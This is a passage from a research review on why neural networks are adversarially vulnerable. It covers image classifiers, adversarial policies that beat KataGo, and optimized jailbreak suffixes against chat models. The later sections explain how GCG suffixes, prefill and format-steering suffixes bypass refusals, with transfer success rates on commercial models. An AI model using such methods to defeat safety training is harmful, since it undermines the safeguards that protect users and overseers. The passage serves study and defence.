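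For example, suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3 for a feature f, and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 with an invisible change. The feature helps on ordinary pictures, but under attack its average falls to −0.2 and it favours the wrong class. A feature that averages 0.8 and that the attacker can lower by only 0.1 is robust.

Ordinary training rewards accuracy and nothing else, so a network has no reason to prefer ears and tails to an equally predictive pattern that people can't see. To show that such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment:

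1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that depended on the true class.
3. They altered the picture slightly, so that the classifier assigned it to the target class. To a person, it looked the same as before.
4. They replaced the picture's label with the target class. A dog might now have the label "cat".
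5. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the new classifier on the original test pictures, with no alterations and the correct labels.

The table gives its accuracy in percent. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
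| Altered pictures, targets by fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Nearly every label in the altered sets looks wrong to a person, yet the new classifier learned to label ordinary pictures correctly. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target class, because the second classifier would have learned nothing useful from quirks of the first. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

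The result with random targets has another possible explanation. An alteration that makes a classifier more likely to label a dog "cat" may add a faint trace of a visible, robust feature, such as the shape of an ear, and the new classifier may learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the new classifier's 88% accuracy.

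The fixed rule guards against this. If every dog is labeled as the same wrong class, a classifier that learns from visible shapes will give real dogs that wrong label. So the 43.7% accuracy can't come from visible shapes.

However, the strength of the effect depends on the attack. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) repeated the fixed-rule experiment with a limit on the change to each number. The new classifier gave the correct label for 23.7% of test pictures and the label the rule would assign for 40.4%, so it had learned more from the visible content than from the hidden patterns. With a limit on the total length of the change instead, it gave the correct label for 33.2% and the rule's label for 27.3%.

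Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, the classifier had 42.2% accuracy under changes of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original pictures. Under stronger attacks, with changes of 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the classifier had gone back to using non-robust features, which the edited pictures still contained.

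### Adversarial examples that are plain bugs

Nakkiran accepted that some adversarial examples exploit useful features and tried to build others that don't. He looked for changes to an image that fooled one network while ten others, trained for the same task from different random starting points, still labelled it correctly. A pattern that belonged to the target class should affect all the networks, so this search favours quirks of the one under attack.

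The attack succeeded against the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as an ordinary attack. But the altered pictures fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. The relabelling experiment also failed with these pictures. A classifier trained on them had 2.5% accuracy on the original test and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time. Because the alterations contained nothing useful to learn, the classifier had learned from what the pictures visibly showed.

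Nakkiran also built a task whose data have no weak direction for an attacker to exploit. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training examples, including those with wrong labels, failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorizing the wrong labels.

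Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that bugs do exist and that they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still rely on useful features that an attacker can reverse. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for a link between features and transfer, since the examples with nothing to learn from were also the ones that failed to fool other networks.

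Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks produce bugs. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and counted an alteration that fooled the original as a bug if it hardly changed the copies' outputs. Under changes of up to 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks met their loosest threshold for a bug, compared with 0.2% under changes of up to 8/255. Nakkiran showed that bugs still exist at the larger size, but an attacker who doesn't look for them specifically will usually reverse a useful feature instead.

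Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops and colour changes to deliberately constructed bugs, the network returned to the right label about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Training the network to be less sensitive to small changes in its weights reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but it didn't make the useful features harder to reverse, as adversarial training did.

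### A shortcut and a vulnerability at once

Bugs of this sort fit the vulnerability explanation well. The network's rule may work fine on ordinary pictures, and the attacker has found an accident of one training run. Non-robust features are harder to assign to either explanation.

A network that uses a non-robust feature is relying on something that predicts the label on new pictures as well as old ones, so its answers are correct by the standard of its training. But someone who asks for a cat detector wants it to respond to the animal, not to an invisible pattern in the pixels. The network's rule is a shortcut because it passes ordinary tests while tracking something other than the intended property. The failure also requires a deliberate search and doesn't appear on ordinary pictures, as the vulnerability explanation predicts, so both descriptions are correct.

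The SNLI cue "nobody" was a clearer case, because it was an accident of how crowd workers wrote sentences. A classifier that relied on it would probably do worse on sentences from another source. A non-robust feature could be a similar accident of how someone collected the photographs, or it could be a real regularity in cat photographs from any source. The relabelling experiment can't distinguish these, because its test pictures come from the same source as its training pictures. Testing on pictures from a new source would reveal an accident of collection, but a classifier that relied on a real regularity would keep working on them until someone attacked it.

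The same problem could arise with refusals. Suppose people who want help with a crime tend to phrase their requests in a way that other users rarely do. A model that reacted to the phrasing would refuse quite accurately in everyday use but fail when an attacker wrote differently. It is partly a matter of terminology whether to call this a shortcut or a vulnerability, but an experiment can test whether the model also fails when an ordinary user happens to phrase a harmful request unusually.

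### More features than dimensions

Another account starts from the hypothesis that a network stores each feature as a direction in the space of activations. A layer with 512 activations can fit at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more features if their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are absent from any given input, so overlapping features seldom interfere with one another.

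The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length one), then the network's reading of feature j is

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

The sum is zero when the directions are at right angles. Suppose instead that 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. An attacker who raises one of them by 0.05 changes the reading of feature j by only 0.005, but raising all 100 changes it by 0.5, which may be enough to change the label. Ordinary pictures rarely raise so many unrelated features together, so a classifier can do well in training without being able to resist this attack.

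Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea, which Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2022. They used toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The networks represent more features when each one is rarer in the data, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features occurred. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features paired up in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse effect by training similar networks adversarially, which reduced superposition. Many of these networks were more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as their number.

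In ResNet18, a real image classifier, the researchers could change robustness and measure the effect on superposition, but not the reverse, because nobody has a way to set the level of superposition directly. They compared versions given adversarial training of different strengths. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time and should do worse when many features overlap. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. In another test, as the account predicts, pictures altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as ordinary pictures did.

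Superposition may have fallen in ResNet18 as a side effect of adversarial training, without having caused the vulnerability. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues' account implies, fewer features remain to be packed together. Only the toy networks provide evidence that changing superposition changes robustness, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in real models.

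In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used the overlaps between features in a toy classifier to predict which change to the input would do the most damage. The predicted change was nearly parallel to the one a gradient-guided search found, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, so that superposition was unnecessary, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

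Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. With ten classes squeezed into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of an attack's effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Strong regularization (a penalty on large weights) also raised the correlation without a narrow layer, because the network then used fewer of its dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

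Superposition is the purest version of the vulnerability explanation among these accounts. A network could have exactly the right features and still fail, because an attacker can activate one of them through the others. Making the network robust would also mean storing fewer features, since they could not overlap as much.

### What carries over to language models

None of these papers tests its explanation by attacking a language model. CLIP processes both text and images, but Salvatore and colleagues altered only the images. The closest test in language is still Wallace and colleagues' work on SNLI classifiers.

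The superposition account is probably the easiest to extend to language models, because they almost certainly use superposition. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, which chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 dimensions. Interference might explain why adversarial strings suppress the refusal direction, but the strings might also do so by disturbing a cue detector.

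The geometric results are harder to transfer. Ford and colleagues' formula needs arbitrarily small noise and a distance between inputs, and a prompt made of separate tokens has neither. Random rewordings could replace the noise, and repeatedly sampling prompts would then give an error rate, but there is no known way to derive the distance to the nearest failure from that rate. Salvatore and colleagues suggest extending their approach by counting the token sequences that make a given next token likely, and they expect exponentially many of these to be gibberish. They did not measure the equivalent for refusals, which would be the number of prompts that lead a model to start complying.

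Researchers could adapt the relabelling experiment more directly by training a new classifier on two groups of requests. The first would be harmful requests with strings that made one model comply, labelled "harmless". The second would be harmless requests with strings that made the same model refuse, labelled "harmful". They would then test the classifier on ordinary requests. If it sorted them correctly, the strings would contain cues that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If it sorted them backwards, it would have learned from the requests and found nothing useful in the strings, as happened with Nakkiran's bugs.

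## Superhuman Go programs beaten by a simple strategy

People usually can't see the changes that fool image classifiers, so it is hard to say what the network got wrong. Attacks on programs that play the board game Go are easier to interpret, because a person can follow the moves.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19, and try to control more of the board. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. Much of the skill is judging well in advance which groups will survive.

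KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses both to look ahead at how the game might continue. Programmers measure this look-ahead in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo is extremely strong. When the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played it in July 2026, he had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, so the organizers evidently didn't expect an even game to be close. Shin won two games to one, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026) reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*.

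### Training an opponent against a frozen program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's network stayed frozen while the adversary learned from their games. The adversary couldn't read KataGo's weights, but it could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's likely replies. The adversary started with random weights and first played an early version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it played later versions, and then KataGo with more look-ahead.

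The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead, but lost every game once the researchers added a rule that blocked such passes. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training took.

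The new adversary won by capturing a cyclic group, which is a group of stones connected in a ring. The adversary first places a few stones that look doomed, and KataGo forms the ring by surrounding them. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The researchers thought that in one game, a person who had played for a few months might have found the moves to save the ring.

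The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the patch. The adversary itself used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no look-ahead) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

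More look-ahead helps. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against more look-ahead sets its traps further in advance. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

### A weakness that people can describe and use

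The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So beginners beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. This is good evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in KataGo rather than being a better player.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and then used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat several other leading programs.

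The adversary's strategy transferred to other programs much better when a human played it. Without retraining, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A beginner should win none, so these programs must share the weakness. But the adversary chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and these programs often replied differently. Pelrine could adapt, and beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

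The errors in Go share a feature that a person can state in a sentence and use to produce new ones. The geometric account, on which some error lies close to almost every input, would not by itself explain this. The Go errors are also very different from the bugs that Nakkiran built for image classifiers, which fooled one network and hardly affected others.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the weakness inside KataGo's network. They made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The change made almost no difference to the game, since the same groups would survive and the best move was the same. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently in two of the pairs.

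Layer 26 of the network has 256 channels, each a grid of activations covering the board. Two or three of these channels differed across the whole board between the complete ring and the broken one. The same channels also differed between this network and a later version, trained on cyclic positions, when both received the same complete ring. As a control, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed no unusual difference.

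The control makes it unlikely that these channels react to just any small change. They may still be a result of the misjudgement rather than its cause, since the two versions of the network began to diverge in earlier layers. The researchers didn't test this by altering the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, the way Arditi and colleagues altered the refusal direction in chat models.

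### Three attempts at repair

The simplest explanation is that KataGo had trained on too few rings. In December 2022 its creator, David Wu, began having about 0.08% of its training games start from cyclic positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new version that used look-ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated program, and the adversary's win rate rose to 47% at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a 2023 post about the attack, compared such repairs to squeezing a balloon and suspected that the network's design caused the weakness.

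Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **More cyclic positions.** Wu had kept adding positions to KataGo's training, including some from newer attacks. Tseng and colleagues attacked the versions from December 2023 and May 2024.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The adversary took part in 18% of KataGo's practice games.
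- **A different network.** KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that each layer mostly combines information from nearby points. Wu had suggested that it learns a local method for judging whether a group will survive, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals.

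The table gives the adversaries' win rates. The new adversary in the first row played the May 2024 version.

| Defence | Original adversary | New adversary, 4,096 visits | New adversary, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cyclic positions | 0% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | low single digits | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | – | 78% |

Each defence looks good against the original adversary and poor against a new one.

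The amount of computation used for an attack matters in judging these figures. A copy of KataGo would win half its games against KataGo, so anyone who can repeat the whole training can reach 50% without finding any weakness. The new adversaries in the first two rows needed only 9% and 26% as much computation as their opponents. This argument doesn't apply to the transformer, because its adversary had more than four times as much training. But the original adversary, a beginner-level player that had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one, and Pelrine beat it by hand.

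The defences gave some protection. Two other adversaries trained against the nine-round version won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took much less computation than developing one. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to beat them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

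Most of the new adversaries used some variant of the cyclic attack, but most had also started as copies of older cyclic adversaries. Two started from an early version that didn't yet depend on rings. One of these also arrived at a cyclic attack, while the other found a new "gift" attack, which got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it did much worse with more look-ahead. The number of cyclic attacks is therefore weak evidence of how many other weaknesses KataGo has.

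The results show that training on some rings didn't teach KataGo to handle rings in general. The variants differed in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to an amateur, since the usual response is to capture the inner stones before the opponent captures the ring.

The transformer's failure counts against the idea that convolution is the cause. On a small 11 × 11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a cyclic position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains against itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, which never exploits the mistake.

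Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result by mixing convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 positions in which a ring was already on the board. The original adversary beat their purely convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed network in 23.91%. Both networks had learned from human games, so the comparison doesn't cover networks trained by self-play. They also didn't test either network against a newly trained adversary, a test that all three of Tseng and colleagues' defences failed.

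The 2024 win rates may not apply to the large new network that the KataGo project added in April 2026.

### Faulty rule, real skill

The Go results show that a very skilled system can have a faulty general rule. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so a method of judging groups that fails on them barely hurts KataGo's results in training or normal play. Such a method is a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before an automated search found it. So a failure can be meaningful even if someone had to search for it.

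KataGo may simply never have learned a rule about rings, rather than having learned a bad one, which would be closer to mismatched generalization. The failed repairs are some evidence against this. If the only problem were missing examples, adding them should have helped with new variants as well as old ones. Wu's first repair used such examples in only 0.08% of practice games, but the nine-round defence used far more and had the same problem. A much greater variety of rings might still be enough.

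The attack shows a serious fault in how KataGo judges one class of positions, but very little about how it judges the rest, so the 97% loss rate does not show that its skill is shallow. KataGo's judgement recovers when one stone breaks the ring, and it plays at a superhuman level in the positions that arise in normal games, even though it would look worse than a beginner if judged only by its games against this adversary. A program that relied on crude cues throughout would struggle against strong human players, who vary their play and look for mistakes.

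The main evidence for this diagnosis came from people who used the cyclic strategy by hand, other programs that shared the weakness, and pairs of positions that differed only in whether the ring was complete. The win rate alone could not have supported it, because the adversary that exploited early passing also won almost every game when KataGo played without look-ahead, and a single added rule stopped that adversary. Researchers could make similar pairs for a chat model by writing two prompts that request the same harmful thing and differ only in the feature they suspect. If the model refused one and answered the other across many requests and wordings, that would be good evidence that its refusals depend on that feature.

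## Optimized suffixes on chat models

Automated search for adversarial inputs worked on image classifiers years before it worked on chat models. Carlini and colleagues asked whether safety training had made chat models robust or whether the searches were too weak to break them.

One study treated jailbreaks as adversarial examples and looked for the worst message a user could send. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message but couldn't change the marker tokens that a chat program puts after it. An attack succeeded if the model's output contained a chosen toxic phrase. When the added tokens came after the question, the better of two existing search methods succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, an early model with no chat or safety training. It succeeded 61% of the time against LLaMA, which also had no safety training, and 8% of the time against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA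 with safety training.

To check the search methods, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They used brute force on GPT-2 to find strings that made it produce a very rare next token, then had the search methods look for a solution among the same strings. The better method solved 11.1% of the cases and the other 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The searches failed in most cases where a solution was known to exist, so safety training's apparent success against them doesn't show that a model has no weakness.

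Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text. They altered the pictures, for which gradients are a much better guide than for text. These attacks succeeded every time on all four models tested, including one trained on human preferences. They conjectured that a better search over text would succeed too.

### Searching for an agreeable opening

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, confirmed the conjecture the same year. Their method, known as GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a string of tokens after it, an optimized suffix. The search chooses the suffix that minimizes

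L(suffix) = −log p(agreeable opening | request + suffix)

The agreeable opening is a short phrase in which the model accepts and restates the request. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If the opening has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole phrase has a probability of about 0.001 and the loss is 6.9. At 0.9 per token, the probability is 0.35 and the loss is 1.05.

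The search adapts the gradient-guided method that Wallace and colleagues used to find trigger words for SNLI classifiers. It starts with a meaningless string and improves it by replacing one token at a time.

The search objective rewards suffixes that make the model agree in its first few words, and it does not refer to harm. The attack relies on the model's tendency to continue an answer it has begun. An attacker can also exploit this tendency by writing the opening of the answer, a technique called prefill.

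Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix that worked on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. Against Llama-2 7B, their method succeeded on 84% of the new requests. An earlier method succeeded on 35%. It had the same objective but chose which token to replace in a different way. The model and its safety policy were the same in both tests, so the 49-point difference came entirely from the search method. Against Vicuna, both methods succeeded on 98% of the new requests.

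The new requests were similar to the old ones, so the suffixes looked more general than they were. Both sets came from AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful requests that the researchers had written for the purpose. A later study found that 25 of those 500 requests contain the word "bomb".

The suffixes also worked on models that the researchers couldn't inspect. The researchers ran the search on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, and tried the resulting suffixes on commercial models of the time. The table gives success rates in percent over 388 requests.

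| Model | Plain request | Best single suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

An attack on Google's PaLM-2 counted as successful if any of eight responses complied, so the PaLM-2 figures aren't quite comparable with the others. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs and might share the GPT models' weaknesses.

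Success against the commercial models rose during the first half of a search and then fell, even though the suffix kept improving slightly against the models used in the search. A suffix therefore seems to exploit some weaknesses that many models share and others that only the models used in the search have. Attacks on image classifiers showed the same mixture of shared features and bugs.

### Where a suffix acts

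Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied what these suffixes do inside a model. They used GCG to produce 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, optimizing each on one harmful request. They then tested the suffixes on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. They could therefore compare strong suffixes with weak ones from the same search.

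In a transformer, information moves from one token to another only through a step called attention. The experiments rely on this, because researchers can block the attention between two parts of a prompt and see what changes. In a chat model, the prompt ends with marker tokens that close the user's message and open the assistant's. The model computes the first word of its reply from the representation of the last marker.

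Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and prevented one later part of the text at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when they did this to the chat template markers, but attacks only occasionally failed when they did it to other parts, such as the agreeable opening of the answer.

The suffix does more at the markers than make an agreeable opening likely, which is all the search optimized it to do. The researchers tested whether blocking works only because it keeps the model from producing an agreeable first word. When they supplied that word themselves, blocking still stopped nearly every attack. When they supplied a whole agreeable opening, blocking still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

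The patching experiment ran in the opposite direction. The researchers made 300 pairs of prompts with the same harmful request, one with a suffix that worked and one with a suffix that failed. They copied what attention had delivered to the markers in the successful prompt into the markers of the failed one. The model then complied in most cases, even though its prompt still contained the failed suffix. Extending the copy to the first few tokens of the answer raised the success rate slightly.

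Blocking shows that the path from the suffix to the markers is almost always necessary for the attack, and patching shows that what reaches the markers is usually sufficient for it to succeed. However, the patch copies everything that attention delivered to the markers, from the request as well as the suffix, so it shows where the attack acts but not what the suffix changed.

### Crowding out the request

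To compare how much different parts of the prompt affect the last marker, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. In each layer, attention adds a vector Y to the marker's representation, and Y is the sum of a contribution yᵢ from each token i. The dominance of a group of tokens T is

D(T) = ⟨Σ yᵢ, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖², with the sum over the tokens in T

The angle brackets denote the dot product, so the score measures how much of Y the group contributes in Y's direction. The scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. Here is an invented example with two dimensions instead of thousands.

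| Part of the prompt | Contribution | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 1) | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| Request | (0.5, −1) | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| Everything else | (0.5, 0) | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| Total, Y | (4, 0) | 1 |

The request contributes fairly strongly in the second dimension, but the suffix cancels this contribution and the score does not count it. A low score means that the request has little influence on the overall result, either because it contributes little or because something else counteracts it.

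Ben-Tov and colleagues paired 30 harmful requests with several kinds of added text: random characters or words, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, forceful demands to begin with a greeting, a hand-written jailbreak, and GCG suffixes. The GCG suffixes were about 1.5 times as dominant as the other kinds, averaged over the upper half of the layers. In some layers they accounted for nearly all of what attention delivered, and in successful attacks the request's share was very small. The researchers call this hijacking.

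Stronger suffixes also tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, dominance in layer 20 had a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which a suffix worked (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). Squaring the correlation suggests that dominance explains about 30% of the variation in rank. The researchers picked layer 20 because it had the highest correlation on a separate set of requests.

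The more widely effective suffixes were more dominant even when the researchers looked only at attempts that the model refused. This suggests that the pattern is not simply a by-product of compliance, although a model that is about to comply may process its prompt differently.

Attacks succeeded less often when the effect was weakened. For every prompt, Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the contributions from the user's message to the markers by attention score and cut the top 1% to a tenth of their size, without using information about which tokens belonged to a suffix. On prompts selected so that about 60% of attacks had worked, the success rate fell to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two percentage points. Together with the blocking experiment, this is good evidence that dominance causes at least part of the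 attack's success, although the main analysis covers one small model and one kind of search.

### A learned cue or a disrupted computation

A dominant suffix could be exploiting a cue, if the model has learned to answer prompts with certain features and the suffix contains a very strong version of one. It could also be disrupting the computation, if a meaningless string draws so much attention that the model's judgement of the request never reaches the markers. The dominance score can't distinguish these cases, because it measures how much a suffix contributes and not what the contribution represents.

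Comparing GCG suffixes with other added text slightly favours the view that the suffixes work by disrupting the model. An instruction about style or a demand for a greeting is a cue that the model has learned to follow, and it works while dominating the model's processing far less than a GCG suffix does. If suffixes were ordinary cues, they shouldn't need to have such abnormal effects inside the model. But the search selects for anything that lowers the loss, so it may have exaggerated a cue far beyond its normal strength.

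The suffix can't completely disrupt how the model processes the request, because the model still answers it. Even if the suffix crowds out the request at the markers, the tokens of the answer can draw on the request directly. The suffix seems to interfere with the decision to refuse but leave the model's understanding of the task mostly intact.

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that suffixes can carry features that mean something to the model, even though the strings are unintelligible and might seem only to disrupt it. Ilyas and colleagues had argued the same for adversarial pictures. Zhao, Li and colleagues collected 1,000 harmless prompts and had a model answer them either as poems or in a structured, point-by-point format. For each format, they searched for a suffix that made a model answer that way. The search used no harmful requests. They then added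 the suffixes to 520 harmful requests. All figures are in percent.

| Model | Format the suffix was meant to produce | Harmless answers in that format | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Poem | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | Structured points | 86.8 | 67.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Poem | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Structured points | 88.6 | 88.3 |

On Llama-2, the structured suffix and the poem suffix controlled the format of harmless answers equally well, but only the structured suffix broke refusal. If any influential string could disrupt the model, the poem suffix should have broken refusal too. A plausible explanation is that helpful answers are usually lists of points, so pushing the model strongly towards a list also pushes it towards answering. In that case, the suffix exploits something the model learned, but the learned cue is about how to answer, so the failure is closer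 to competing objectives than to a shortcut for recognizing harm.

Zhao and colleagues also made versions of the suffixes from arbitrary vectors instead of real tokens, which produced an even larger gap on Llama-2 (3.8% against 99.4%). With the poem version, the model's final activations were almost the same as for the request alone (correlation 0.95). With the structured version, they were closer to those for the suffix alone (correlation 0.78). This makes the comparison less clear, because the suffix that broke refusal also had more influence on the activations relative to the request. The content of the feature may therefore matter less than its strength.

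Zhao and colleagues also ran the search on harmful requests paired with harmful answers and tried the resulting suffixes on harmless prompts. Some suffixes had recognizable effects, such as answers in the style of a programming lesson or very repetitive answers. Others had no effect that the researchers could identify, and they acknowledge that these may contain no feature, or one that people can't recognize.

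### Transfer between models

A cue that many models have learned should work on many models, while an accident of one network's weights should not. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested a version of this idea on 20 open models. They considered two models similar if both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their activations. For each model, they drew a link from every prompt to its nearest neighbours, and then computed

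similarity = (links found in both models) / (links found in either model)

They also ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model and measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor between very similar models, and it was also good between some dissimilar ones. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, it improved fairly steadily with similarity.

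Similar models might share weaknesses because they had similar safety training. To rule this out, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions only. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated, and so did suffixes from a new search. The imitating model had never seen how the other responded to harmful requests, so it couldn't have copied a faulty rule for refusing them. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text in general, and that the failure of safety training to generalize is only part of the explanation.

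This is the best evidence that models share the weakness. It counts against both the idea that each suffix exploits a quirk of one network and the simplest shortcut explanation, in which the model learned a bad cue from its safety data. But imitation passes on stylistic habits as well as representations, and Zhao and colleagues' structured suffix worked by exploiting such a habit. The large set of jailbreaks covered 33 strategies, including role play and encoded text, so only the experiment with new suffixes bears directly on suffix search.

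### What the refusal direction adds

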